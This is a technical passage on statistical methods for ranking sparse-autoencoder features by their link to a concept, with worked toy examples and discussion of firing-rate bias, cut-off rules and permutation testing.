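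Multiplying the difference by MI can help when a feature fires strongly but on few statements. Suppose a temple feature fires on a single Japanese statement, with an activation of 15. Its difference for Japan is 3.33, slightly above the rice feature's, but its MI is only 0.197 bits. Its product is 0.66, so rice moves back to first place.

Khanuja and colleagues then use the features with high MI to find which country a generated text most resembles. The text "A warm cup of tea" activates only the tea feature, at 8. Subtracting the overall means of the rice, baseball and tea features from the text's activations gives (−1.56, −1.44, 5.78). They compare this list with each country's list of differences using cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. The results are 0.955 for the United Kingdom, −0.279 for Japan and −0.598 for the United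 States. They use MI only to select the features for this comparison, not to weight them.

### When all countries share one weight

The MI in this product is calculated from the full country label, so a given feature has the same weight in every country's ranking. The weight shows that the feature separates some countries, but not necessarily the one in question.

Suppose we have equal numbers of texts about Turkey, Egypt, Greece and Peru. One feature responds to Arabic words and fires on 90% of the Egyptian texts and 40% of the Turkish ones. Another responds to Turkish baths and fires on 20% of the Turkish texts. Neither fires on any other texts, and both have an activation of 10 whenever they fire.

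| | Arabic words | Turkish baths |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey's difference from the mean | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| MI with full country label | 0.550 bits | 0.106 bits |
| Product | **0.41** | 0.16 |
| MI, Turkey versus rest | 0.006 bits | 0.106 bits |
| Product | 0.005 | **0.16** |

When MI uses the full label, the Arabic feature ranks first for Turkey, although its difference is only half as large as the other feature's. Its weight is high mainly because it separates Egypt from Greece and Peru. With one-versus-rest MI, its weight is almost zero, because it fires on 40% of Turkish texts and 30% of the others. Ranking by difference alone would also put these two features in the right order, so the shared weight makes the ranking worse here.

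One-versus-rest MI is therefore the better weight for a ranking meant to describe one country. It requires a separate calculation for each country, but this takes little time with on/off counts. In the toy example, it lowers tea's score for the United Kingdom from 0.85 to 0.50 and leaves the scores of rice for Japan and baseball for the United States unchanged, because each of those features fires for only one country.

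### What the ranking found in Gemma-2-9B

Khanuja and colleagues applied the product to SAE features from all 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B, with about 16,000 features per layer. They took the feature descriptions from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatically generated explanations. They also looked for shared features, meaning those among the 50 most active for at least three countries.

| Countries | Shared features listed | What some of them respond to |
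|---|---|---|
| China, Japan, South Korea, Thailand | 10 | Asian ethnicities, places in China |
| England, Ireland, Scotland, United Kingdom | 7 | British culture, political bodies |
| France, Germany, Italy, Spain | 6 | European nationalities, languages |
| Greece, Italy, Spain, Turkey | 1 | Olives and olive oil |

The East Asian group shows why it helps to read the descriptions as well as the country names. Features about China dominate the group, so a feature near the top for Thailand may have little to do with Thailand. A feature for tea is active for 18 of the 22 countries, most strongly for England, China and Turkey, so its activation for England can be well above the average even though the feature isn't specific to England.

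The list of features unique to single countries covers 12 of the 22 countries. Many of these features concern food. Indian, French, Italian and Spanish cuisine each have one, and Turkey has one for Middle Eastern cuisine. Japan's features include one for governance. Some of the listed features are not strictly unique. The same feature for Islam appears for both Turkey and Egypt, and a feature for places and people in China appears both as unique to China and as shared by the East Asian group.

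Both features listed for Russia concern sanctions, and Khanuja and colleagues conclude that the model's training data presents Russia mainly through geopolitics. That may be true, but the ranking used statements about culture, few of which are likely to mention sanctions. The features may respond to Russia in general, with descriptions that reflect the news stories that activate them most strongly. The description of one feature, "Russia, sanctions", fits this reading. A separate list for the first 16 layers also includes a feature for Russian history and culture.

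Some entries in that list are odd. A feature described as being about India appears for Australia, one about Chinese people and culture appears for South Korea, and one about African countries appears for Thailand. The shared weight could explain this, since a feature that separates India from other countries would also have high MI in Australia's ranking. But the India feature also appears in the list of shared features for Australia, Canada and Israel, and not for India, so a wrong description is at least as likely an explanation. The published lists omit the differences and MI values, so readers cannot tell which factor put a feature there.

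### Whether combining the measures helps

None of these studies compares difference × MI with difference alone or MI alone. Khanuja and colleagues use the product to list features, but for steering they select features by MI and then use the plain difference, so the success of their steering is not evidence for the product.

Gurnee and colleagues (2023) made the closest comparison of the separate measures. They selected neurons by several methods, trained a classifier on the selected neurons, and measured its F1 on new texts. The scores below are averages over models and labels, using the best layer for each.

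| Selection method | F1, one neuron | F1, eight neurons | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.26 s |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.29 s |
| MI | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 s |
| Classifier coefficients | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 s |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 s |

Mean difference and MI performed almost equally well, and mean difference took about a hundredth of the time. However, all the methods started from neurons that had already passed the mean-difference filter, so the MI result describes a two-stage selection and does not show how MI would do on neurons with a small mean difference. The experiment also used neurons, which do not have the many exact zeros of SAE features. Still, if two measures pick almost equally good predictors, multiplying them is unlikely to improve prediction by much.

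Methods that consider neurons together gave the best results with eight neurons. Scoring neurons one at a time can fill a list with near-duplicates, and neither a product of the two measures nor a signed score prevents this.

Knauer and colleagues compared their front with neurons chosen by two kinds of sparse classifier. The classifiers found only part of the front and missed the most selective pairs. Knauer and colleagues conclude that an exhaustive search is necessary. But they defined the front by saliency and selectivity, so a method that optimises prediction wouldn't necessarily find it. The comparison shows that the methods select neurons by different criteria, but not which neurons are more useful.

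Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a related product in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, using image generators edited to suppress a concept. They multiplied each feature's standardised difference by a measure of how much the edit had weakened that difference. Adding the top features back into the edited model restored the concept more often than adding random features did, mainly for objects and nudity. This comparison does not show that the product picks better features than either factor alone.

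A better formula also cannot correct for a confounded comparison. Ma and colleagues ranked features by the ratio of their firing rates on reasoning text to those on ordinary text. For one model and dataset, 96 of the top 100 features responded to particular words inserted into ordinary text, and none of the other four turned out to represent reasoning. If a word is common in one group of texts and rare in the other, a feature that responds to it will have both a large activation difference and high MI, so the product of the two will also rank it highly.

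Adding a different kind of information may help more than combining two scores computed from the same table. Guo and colleagues compared several selection rules by removing the chosen features and measuring the effect on the model's answers to new prompts. One rule used attribution, an estimate of how much each feature affects the output. In all 28 combinations of model and task, removing the features chosen by attribution had a larger effect than removing those chosen by correlation, a rank test or classifier coefficients. For finding features that influence the model, this is stronger evidence than any available for difference × MI.

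### Where to cut the list

A ranking orders every feature, including tens of thousands that have nothing to do with the concept, so the researcher has to decide how many to keep.

Keeping **a fixed number** of features is the simplest rule. Upadhyaya and Sikdar keep the top five per language and layer, which they describe as a coarse approximation of the full set. Lists of the same length are easy to compare. But if a concept has 2 good features, a list of 5 contains 3 weak ones, and if it has 40, the list misses 35. Appapogu and colleagues tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 features and reported the number that worked best for each concept. This is a good approach when a task provides a measure of success, as long as the researcher chooses the number using different data from the data used for the final result.

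**A minimum score** lets the length of the list vary, but it is hard to set when the score is the product of the two measures. A score of 0.5 could mean a difference of 5 and an MI of 0.1 bits, or a difference of 1 and an MI of 0.5 bits. The same threshold would also be stricter for features with small activations. Results from genetics suggest caution with thresholds on the difference too. In *Validation of differential gene expression algorithms*, methods that kept only genes above a fixed fold change never ranked among the best four on either of two measures of predictive accuracy. A method that shrank fold changes towards zero, without a hard threshold, did better.

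**A cumulative share of MI** is the rule that Khanuja and colleagues use. With the features sorted by MI, they keep the first *k* that reach a share ρ of the total:

*I*₁ + *I*₂ + … + *I*ₖ ≥ ρ × (sum over all features)

They set ρ to 0.1 and describe this as selecting the top 10% of features. But ρ is a fraction of the total MI, so the description is correct only if every feature has the same MI. Otherwise, the top features have above-average MI, and fewer than 10% of the features account for 10% of the total MI.

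The gap can be very large. Suppose there are 10,000 features and MI is inversely proportional to rank, so the second feature has half the MI of the first, the third has a third, and so on. The first feature alone then holds just over 10% of the total MI. The top 1,000 features, or 10%, hold about 76%.

The rule selected far fewer than 10% of the features in the study. Using the CANDLE statements alone, it kept 4,473 features from Gemma-2-2B. Even with the smaller of the two SAE sizes used for that model, this is only about 1% of the features, since 26 layers of about 16,400 make roughly 426,000. The study reports the same 4,473 as 37.4% of a "total feature set" of 11,961. That cannot be the full set the rule was applied to, because the rule takes the features with the highest MI first, and so never needs more than 10% of them to reach 10% of the MI. It could be the number of features included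 in at least one of the two selections, but the study doesn't define the term.

The total also includes the upward bias in the MI of unrelated features. In the earlier example with 1,000 informative and 100,000 uninformative features, this bias raised the number kept from 100 to about 560. Suppose a wider SAE, applied to the same concept and texts, has the same 1,000 informative features but 400,000 uninformative ones. The uninformative features would add about 970 nats to the total, compared with 52 from the informative ones. The same cut-off would keep all 1,000 informative features and more than 10,000 uninformative ones.

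Subtracting each feature's average MI under shuffled labels from its measured MI before summing removes most of this effect. Researchers should report the number of features kept along with ρ, since the same ρ can produce lists of very different lengths.

A single cut-off for all countries can also leave some with few features. The rule ranks features by how well they separate any of the countries, so countries with many distinctive features may fill most of the list. A feature that only weakly distinguishes Scotland from England could fall below the cut-off before its difference for Scotland is considered. Ranking features separately for each country by a one-versus-rest score, with a cut-off for each list, avoids this.

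## How firing rate distorts each score

Some features fire on half of all texts and others on a handful. Every score discussed so far depends on this firing rate as well as on how closely a feature follows the concept. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 texts about Turkey, 1,000 others, and these four invented features:

- Feature A responds to the Bosphorus. It fires on 20 Turkey texts and no others, with an activation of 10.
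- Feature B responds to travel writing. It fires on 600 Turkey texts and 400 others, also at 10.
- Feature C has nothing to do with Turkey. It fires on a single text, at 10, and that text happens to be about Turkey.
- Feature D responds to an odd string of characters. It fires on 10 Turkey texts and no others, but at 250.

| Feature | Difference | MI (bits) | Difference × MI | Precision | Recall | F1 |
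|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.0020 | 100% | 2% | 0.04 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.029 | 0.058 | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.000005 | 100% | 0.1% | 0.002 |
| D | 2.5 | 0.005 | 0.013 | 100% | 1% | 0.02 |

The MI values come from the formula for two equal groups in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, with each feature counted as either on or off. D has the largest difference, B has the highest MI and the highest product, and A, C and D tie on precision. A researcher who wants to know what the model represents about Turkey would probably choose A, but A doesn't rank first alone on any score in the table.

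### The ceiling on MI

MI is symmetric, so it also equals the entropy of the feature's firing minus the entropy that remains once you know the label. It therefore cannot exceed the entropy of the feature's firing. A fires on 1% of all texts, so its entropy is 0.081 bits, while B fires on half of them, so its entropy is 1 bit.

The real limit for A is lower still. When A fires, it removes all uncertainty about the label, which is 1 bit with equal groups, but it fires on only 1% of texts, so this contributes 0.01 × 1 = 0.010 bits. The texts where A doesn't fire add almost nothing. No feature that fires on 1% of these texts could score higher. B never removes all uncertainty, but it provides some information on every text. When B fires, the probability that the text is about Turkey rises from 50% to 60%, and when it doesn't, the probability falls to 40%. Either result gives 0.029 bits. A feature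 with perfect precision would have to fire on 57 Turkey texts to match that.

This doesn't mean that MI always ranks frequent features higher. For two equal groups and a weak relationship, the earlier approximation of MI, *d*²/8 nats, works out at roughly

(*p*(A) − *p*(B))² / (8*m*(1 − *m*))

where *p*(A) and *p*(B) are the firing rates in the two groups and *m* is their average. If two features have the same precision, the gap between their rates grows in proportion to *m*, so the more frequent feature has the higher MI. If they have the same gap, the rarer one does.

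The seventh- and ninth-ranked slang features in *A Universal Vibe?* illustrate the second case. Both fired about 17 percentage points more often on slang than on literal language, but the ninth almost never fired on literal language. With equal numbers of slang and literal examples, the seventh feature's MI would be 0.025 bits and the rarer ninth feature's would be 0.083 bits, more than three times as high.

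B's advantage in MI also depends on the relative size of the groups. If Turkey is one of 22 equally common countries, and A and B fire at the same rates as before on Turkey texts and on the others, B's one-versus-rest MI is only 1.25 times A's, compared with 2.9 times when the groups are equal. A firing of A is more informative when Turkey texts are rare, because it identifies something that was unlikely beforehand.

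Dividing MI by the feature's own entropy overcorrects. A scores 0.125, D 0.110, C 0.081 and B 0.029, so C, which fired once by accident, scores almost three times as high as B. Dividing by the square root of the product of the label's and the feature's entropies gives a more reasonable order: 0.035 for A, 0.029 for B, 0.024 for D and 0.006 for C. But A's lead over B is narrow and would disappear if A fired on 10 texts instead of 20.

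### Rare features with very large activations

D has the largest difference because ten texts with activations of 250 add up to 2,500, while B's 200 extra Turkey texts at 10 add up to 2,000. Capping all activations at 50 would reduce D's difference from 2.5 to 0.5.

Cohen's *d* also removes most of D's advantage, because D's few large values increase its spread as well as its mean. *d* is 0.20 for A, 0.41 for B, 0.04 for C and 0.14 for D. B still scores about twice as high as A, so standardising corrects for activation size but not for firing rate.

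In real SAEs, size and rate may also be related. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) plots firing frequency against average activation when firing for the 49,152 features of an SAE trained on an image model. Most features fall into two clusters, one that fires rarely and weakly and another that fires often and strongly. If language-model features behave similarly, a raw difference favors frequent features on both counts, because it multiplies rate by size. Features like D would be exceptions to this pattern, but they still matter because a ranking picks out exceptions.

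Extreme activations can come from the model itself. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a few enormous values can put up to 99.9% of the variance of a model's internal states along a single direction. Sparse features can reconstruct that direction in more than one way, so each training run of the SAE uses different features for it, and those features then dominate rankings of importance to the model. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards, the share of the top 50 features with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

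They ranked features by importance, not by association with a concept. But a ranking by raw difference could rank the same features highly if the tokens that cause extreme values are more common in one group of texts. Listing each feature's largest activation beside its mean is enough to reveal the problem.

### Perfect precision by accident

A and C both have 100% precision, but only A responds to something Turkish. When the two groups of texts are the same size, an unrelated feature that fires on a single text has a 50% chance of firing on a Turkey text. If an SAE has 1,000 such features, about 500 of them will have perfect precision. An unrelated feature that fires on 20 texts has only about a one in a million chance that all 20 are Turkey texts.

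A ranking by precision alone would therefore begin with hundreds of features like C. Any score that depends only on the ratio of firing rates has the same weakness, because the same ratio can come from few firings or many.

### Multiplying compounds the effect

B's difference is 10 times A's and its MI is 2.9 times A's, so the product of the two is about 29 times as large. Both factors increase with firing rate, so multiplying them does not correct for it here. Among features with the same activation size and perfect precision, doubling the number of firings doubles the difference and roughly doubles the MI, so the product roughly quadruples. A fires 20 times as often as C, and its product is about 400 times as large.

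A feature with perfect precision and an activation of 10 would have to fire on 106 Turkey texts to overtake B's product, compared with 57 to overtake B on MI alone. Multiplying does help with D, whose low MI moves it from first place to second, but D still scores six times as high as A because its difference is so large.

Grant and colleagues multiplied Cohen's *d* by firing frequency, so their score favours frequent features by design. If frequency means the share of texts on which a feature fires, B scores about 100 times as high as A.

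In practice, the choice of score can matter less than these examples suggest. Ma and colleagues show a comparison for one model, layer and dataset, where the top 100 features by Cohen's *d* overlapped substantially with the top 100 by each of their two other scores. When two groups are very different, such as worked solutions and web text, many features can separate them clearly and score well on all three. Firing rate has more influence once the strong features run out and only weak and narrow ones are left to rank.

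### When the frequent feature is the better choice

B is the better feature for some tasks, such as labeling all 2,000 texts using only one feature, where B would get 60% right and A 51%. B has the higher MI because MI measures how much a feature reveals about an average text.

B's advantage is also useful when texts come in batches. Suppose each batch contains 100 texts, all about Turkey or all about something else, with equal numbers of both kinds of batch. B fires on about 60 texts in a Turkey batch and 40 in any other, so a cut-off at 50 identifies the batch correctly about 98% of the time. A never fires in the wrong kind of batch, but it doesn't fire on any text in 13% of Turkey batches, so it identifies the batch correctly about 93% of the time. A researcher who wants to measure how much of a large collection concerns Turkey could reasonably prefer B, provided travel writing stays equally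 common in both kinds of text.

B is a poor choice when the concept is rare and each alarm takes time or money to handle. If only 1% of texts are about Turkey, B's precision falls from 60% to 1.5%. A's precision could also fall, to as low as 6%, because its zero false alarms on 1,000 texts without the concept are consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%. To check a detector for a rare concept, you need far more than 1,000 such texts.

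B's F1 of 0.60 is lower than that of a feature that fires on every text. Such a feature has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 0.67, even though it can't distinguish texts about Turkey from other texts. F1 is only meaningful when compared with this baseline, which depends on the share of texts about the concept.

### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 metrics that researchers use to judge whether a description fits a unit in a neural network. A unit here can be a neuron, an SAE feature or the output of a simple classifier. They started with a concept that matched the unit and then damaged its labels in two ways:

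- In the missing-labels test, they removed half of the concept's labels at random, as though the description were too narrow ("black cat" for a unit that fires on all cats).
- In the extra-labels test, they added labels to random inputs until there were twice as many, as though the description were too broad ("animal" for a unit that fires only on dogs).

A sound metric should give the damaged labels a lower score. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled each metric and counted the share of units for which its score fell by more than 0.001. They ran the tests on real units from image and language models, and on ideal units that fired exactly when the concept was present. A metric passed if the share was above 90% in every test. These are some of the results for real units:

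| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |
| AUC, unit predicting concept | 52.8% | 100% | no |
| AUC, concept predicting unit | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
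| Precision | 98.7% | 0% | no |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |

IoU is the number of inputs where the concept is present and the unit fires, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the unit's activation as the thing to predict, so their "recall" is precision in the table above, and vice versa.

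Results on ideal units show why some metrics failed. Oikarinen and colleagues varied the share of inputs containing the concept from about half down to 0.01%. When they removed half the labels, F1 fell by about a third at every frequency, but the drop in the difference in means shrank as the concept became rarer. It was 0.22 when half the inputs contained the concept, 0.0033 at 1%, and 0.0003 at 0.1%.

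Suppose an ideal unit has an activation of 1 on the 0.1% of inputs that contain the concept and 0 on all others. If half of the inputs that contain the concept lose their labels, the mean activation over the remaining labelled inputs is still 1. The mean over the unlabelled inputs rises only from 0 to about 0.0005, because nearly all of them have an activation of 0. The difference therefore falls only from 1 to about 0.9995, even though half of the inputs that contain the concept are now mislabelled.

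The results were similar with real categories. For one image model, Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random half of the labels with the concept's largest subclass in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. The difference in means then fell for 52% of units, compared with 58% for random removal.

### From one feature to many

These tests vary the concept for a fixed unit, but a ranking compares features for a fixed concept, so the results do not carry over directly. The equivalent tests would keep the Turkey label fixed, start with a feature that fires on exactly the Turkey texts, then either remove half its firings or double them by adding firings on random other texts.

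F1, IoU and correlation do not change, because they are symmetric in firings and labels. The difference in means does change, and its weakness is now features that are too broad. Features that are too narrow are easy to spot, because a feature that loses half its firings also loses half its difference, however rare the concept is. But if the concept makes up a share *w* of the texts, doubling the firings of a feature that matches the concept exactly lowers the difference from 1 to 1 − *w*/(1 − *w*), which is still close to 1 when the concept is rare.

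Suppose a dataset covers 22 equally common countries. A feature that fires on every Turkey text and on just as many texts about other countries has a precision of only 50%, but its difference in means is about 95% of a perfect Turkey feature's. If there were only two equally common countries, such a feature would fire on every text and its difference would be zero. The difference in means is therefore safer when the two groups being compared are similar in size, but it is poor at detecting overly broad features when one group is compared with many others combined.

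Oikarinen and colleagues did not test ordinary MI. It is symmetric in firings and labels, so we can calculate its result for an ideal feature from the formula. If the concept appears in 0.1% of texts, MI falls by 54% when the feature loses half its firings and by 18% when its firings double. MI divided by the label's entropy would therefore pass both tests at that frequency.

Passing does not remove the preference for frequent features, however. All five metrics that passed rank B first:

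| Metric | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| AUPRC, concept predicting firing | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| IoU | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| F1 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

The tests check whether wrong labels lower a metric's score for a unit, but not whether scores for a rare feature and a frequent one are comparable. Of the five metrics, correlation is the least affected by firing rate. B's correlation is twice A's, while its F1 score is 15 times A's.

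A second experiment by Oikarinen and colleagues is closer to a ranking, because it compares scores across units. They took units whose function they knew, mostly from the final layers of classifiers, scored every pairing of unit and concept, and measured how consistently the correct pairings ranked highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0, correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, F1 0.81 and the difference in means 0.70. One likely reason for the difference in means' lower score is that it depends on each unit's scale, which matters when ranking many units together. SAE features fire much more rarely than many of these units, so the exact figures may not apply to them.

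Cosine similarity is also sensitive to constant shifts in a neuron's activations. In one test, adding the same constant to every activation made cosine similarity almost useless and left the other metrics unchanged, though such a shift changes nothing important about the neuron. Correlation avoids this problem because it subtracts the mean first.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, keep the concept fixed and compare features, as a ranking does. They work with images and look for features that match annotations such as "striped belly". They deliberately ignore activation strength, which would remove D's advantage, and recommend a version of F1 that gives precision more weight:

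*F*β = (1 + β²) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall)

Ordinary F1 is the case β = 1, and smaller values favour precision. Klotz and colleagues tried 1, 0.5 and 0.25. A would score 0.04, 0.09 and 0.26 at these values, but B would score 0.60 each time because its precision and recall are equal. A overtakes B only when β is below about 0.12, so a modest shift towards precision is not enough to bring very narrow features to the top. It helps more when researchers select features as a set, as Klotz and colleagues do. Thirty features like A, each firing on a different 20 Turkey texts, would together match B's recall with no false alarms and reach an F1 of 0.75.

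### The same problem with words

Researchers who classify documents met this problem decades ago, when they had to choose which words to use. Yang and Pedersen (1997), in *A Comparative Study on Feature Selection in Text Categorization*, compared five ways of scoring words. Their terms can mislead a modern reader. What they call "information gain" is the MI described here, while their "mutual information" is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which looks only at the case where the word is present and the label applies:

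PMI = log [ *p*(*f*, *l*) / (*p*(*f*) · *p*(*l*)) ] = log (precision / share of texts with the label)

For a fixed label, PMI therefore depends only on precision and ranks features in the same order. A, C and D all have a PMI of 1 bit, and B has 0.26 bits. Like precision, PMI gives high scores to features such as C that match the label by accident.

Yang and Pedersen found that PMI performed relatively poorly, and attributed this to its bias towards rare words and its sensitivity to errors in the estimated probabilities. Information gain was one of the two most effective scores. They used it to discard up to 98% of the distinct words in a collection of Reuters news stories, and the classifier became slightly more accurate.

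They also found that a word's information gain was strongly correlated with the number of documents containing it. Keeping the most common words worked about as well for classification, so they recommended this when computing information gain would take too much computation. The correlation is a problem for someone who wants to describe a concept, because a ranking by MI may partly be a ranking by frequency. A quick check is to compute the correlation between the features' scores and their firing rates. If it is high, the ranking may be little more informative than a list of the most active features.

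### Remedies and what they cost

**A minimum number of firings** removes accidents like C. A minimum of 5 would remove C and keep the other three features, but a minimum of 50 would also remove A. The right minimum depends on both the features and the number of texts. A feature that fires on 2% of Turkey texts would fire on 20 out of 1,000, but on only about 4 of the roughly 197 statements per country that Khanuja and colleagues used. With so few texts, any minimum high enough to exclude accidents would also exclude many narrow but genuine features, and the only real solution is to collect more texts.

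A minimum firing count can exclude most of an SAE's features. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, required at least 100 firings in 1.31 million tokens. In an SAE with 64 active features per token, 97.3% of features met this requirement, but only 21.4% did in an SAE with 256. Some of the excluded features may never fire, in which case removing them does no harm, but the researcher should report how many features a minimum removes.

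The same rule can apply to labels. Knauer and colleagues dropped diagnoses with fewer than 100 cases, because many of the more specific codes occurred in only one or a few records. Their results therefore don't cover rare diagnoses.

**Shrinkage** lowers scores that rest on little evidence instead of excluding features outright. Word statistics often uses it, and the simplest version adds some imaginary firings to each feature before computing its precision. With ten imaginary firings, split evenly between the groups, the results are:

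| Feature | Observed precision | After shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 20, 100% | 25 of 30, 83% |
| D | 10 of 10, 100% | 15 of 20, 75% |
| B | 600 of 1,000, 60% | 605 of 1,010, 60% |
| C | 1 of 1, 100% | 6 of 11, 55% |

This puts A first and C last. The drawback is that the researcher has to choose how many imaginary firings to add. With two instead of ten, C would have a precision of 67% and rank above B. With 200, A would have a precision of 55% and rank below B. It helps to try several values and check which features stay near the top. Shrinkage also leaves D in second place, because it corrects for the number of firings but not for what triggers them.

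Using a significance score instead of shrinkage favours frequent features again. B's precision of 60% is 6.3 standard errors above the 50% expected by chance, while A's 100% is only 4.5 standard errors above it, because B fires 50 times as often.

**Comparing features within bands of firing rate** ranks A against other features that fire on about 1% of texts, and B against those that fire on about half. Lim, Dasari and colleagues used such bands to check their finding that a geometric property of features predicted which ones would reappear when they retrained an SAE. The property predicted this about equally well in each tenth of the features by firing frequency. When they compared features from two training runs, they used random features with matching frequencies as a control. A concept ranking can use the same two checks.

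A more exact version divides each feature's MI by the highest MI possible at its firing rate. A, C and D all score 100% and B scores 3%, so this works only with a minimum number of firings. With bands, the researcher has several lists and must decide how many features to take from each. The best feature in a band may still be weak, and a band of very frequent features may contain few candidates. Bands are better suited to description, where a mix of broad and narrow features is useful, than to detection, where only overall performance matters.

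Listing precision and recall beside the score requires only extra space. The list should also include the number of firings, since a precision of 100% means little without it. For the four features here, these columns would show that A is narrow, B is broad and C's association with the concept is probably accidental. They would not reveal the problem with D, so the list also needs the average and largest activations.

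Plotting the features can also help. Lim, Choi and colleagues coloured each point in their plot by "label entropy", which is low when the images that activate a feature most strongly share one label and high when they have many. They could not interpret many of the rare, weak features with high label entropy, and found more interpretable ones in the frequent, strong cluster. But they judged interpretability by looking at examples, and label entropy is unreliable for the rarest features, because a feature that fires on a single image always has a label entropy of zero.

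## Checking for chance, instability and overlapping features

Some feature will rank first even when none of them is related to the label. If a researcher tests 16,000 unrelated features at a 5% significance threshold, about 800 will pass by chance. With 100 texts in each group, the highest Cohen's *d* among 16,000 independent features would be about 0.56 on average, which is conventionally a medium effect, but that feature's *d* would drop to about zero on new texts.

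Very rare features slightly reduce the number of false passes. If a feature fires on only four texts and the two groups are the same size, the probability that all four are in the concept group by chance is one in 16, or about 6%, so the feature cannot reach the 5% level. An SAE with thousands of moderately active features will still produce hundreds of false passes.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test measures what chance alone produces with the same texts and features:

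1. Compute every feature's score with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the texts, leaving each text's activations as they are.
3. Compute every score again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 *B* times.
5. For each feature, count the shuffles in which its score was at least as high as with the real labels. Call this number *b*.

*p*-value = (*b* + 1) / (*B* + 1)

Adding 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements, so the lowest possible *p*-value is about 0.01 with 100 shuffles and 0.001 with 1,000. The test works for any score, including difference × MI, which has no standard formula for significance. Each shuffle must repeat every step that uses the labels, including any initial narrowing of the candidates by mean difference.

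These *p*-values don't account for testing 16,000 features at once. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.000003. A permutation test would need about 320,000 shuffles to reach a *p*-value that low.

A correction that takes less computation is to record only the highest score of any feature in each shuffle. A feature passes if its real score is higher than 95% of these maxima. If no feature is related to the label, the chance of even one false pass is then about 5%. A few hundred shuffles are enough. The method also preserves the correlations between features, so a group of near-duplicates raises the threshold less than the same number of unrelated features would.

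*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* used 200 such shuffles when comparing a model's philosophical answers to open-ended questions with its answers to practical requests, such as recipes. The highest difference in mean activation averaged 1.43 over the shuffles, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 3.34. With the real labels, the highest difference was 31.55, and the feature that the study ranked first had a difference of 11.87. Both are far above the range from the shuffles.

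A single threshold for all features works best when their scores are on the same scale. With raw differences, a few features with very large activations can set the threshold so high that a feature with small activations falls below it even if it follows the label perfectly. Applying the correction to MI, a correlation or Cohen's *d* avoids this.

Knauer and colleagues applied the maximum correction to their hospital data, where 4,608 neurons and 660 diagnostic codes make about three million pairs. A plain 5% test would pass about 150,000 of those pairs by chance. In each permutation, they shuffled the patient records the same way for every code, so codes that often occur together still did. They corrected saliency and selectivity separately, then made a Bonferroni correction for using two scores. Fewer than 1% of the neurons passed, or at most 46. The others may still have weaker relationships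 with the codes, since the correction is strict and the smallest of the four prediction tasks had only 352 records.

### Accepting a known share of false features

The maximum correction suits a researcher for whom one false feature would be costly. Someone who plans to read through 300 features may not mind if 15 are false. False-discovery control limits the expected share of false features among those on the list. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the *p*-values of all *m* features from lowest to highest and finds the largest *k* for which

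*p*ₖ ≤ *k* · *q* / *m*

where *q* is the share of false features that the researcher will accept. The first *k* features pass.

*VFUSE* (Yu and Olson, 2026) used this method to look for features that respond to harmful proteins, such as snake toxins, in a model that designs proteins. It used a Mann–Whitney test to compare each feature's mean activation on harmful and harmless proteins. The test uses the order of the values, which limits the influence of extreme ones. Each SAE had 12,288 features, so without correction about 614 would pass at the 5% level by chance. With false-discovery control at 5%, about 70 features passed at block 6 of the model and about 340 at block 12. The method allows for about 17 false positives among the 340.

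Shuffling the labels can provide similar control when a score has no standard test. If 340 features exceed a cut-off with the real labels, and an average of 17 exceed it with shuffled labels, then about 5% of the 340 are probably false positives.

### Keeping related samples together

A permutation test assumes that any text could equally well have had any other text's label. This assumption fails when texts come in related groups, such as sentences from one article or answers to one prompt. The test then treats each text as separate evidence, although much of the evidence in each text repeats what is in the rest of its group.

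*Steering grids* has this problem. The study collected 100 answers to each of 40 prompts, 20 open-ended and 20 practical, but its permutation test shuffled individual answers. Suppose a tomato feature has an activation of 20 on all 100 answers to a request for a tomato soup recipe, and zero on every other answer. With 2,000 answers in each group, the group means differ by 1.0. Shuffling individual answers puts about half of the 100 in each group, and the difference is usually around 0.1, so the feature would appear strongly linked to practical requests. Shuffling whole prompts keeps the 100 answers together, so the difference is always 1.0 in one direction or the other, and the feature fails the test. The study's largest observed difference might well exceed those produced by shuffling whole prompts, but comparing it with shuffled individual answers overstates the evidence.

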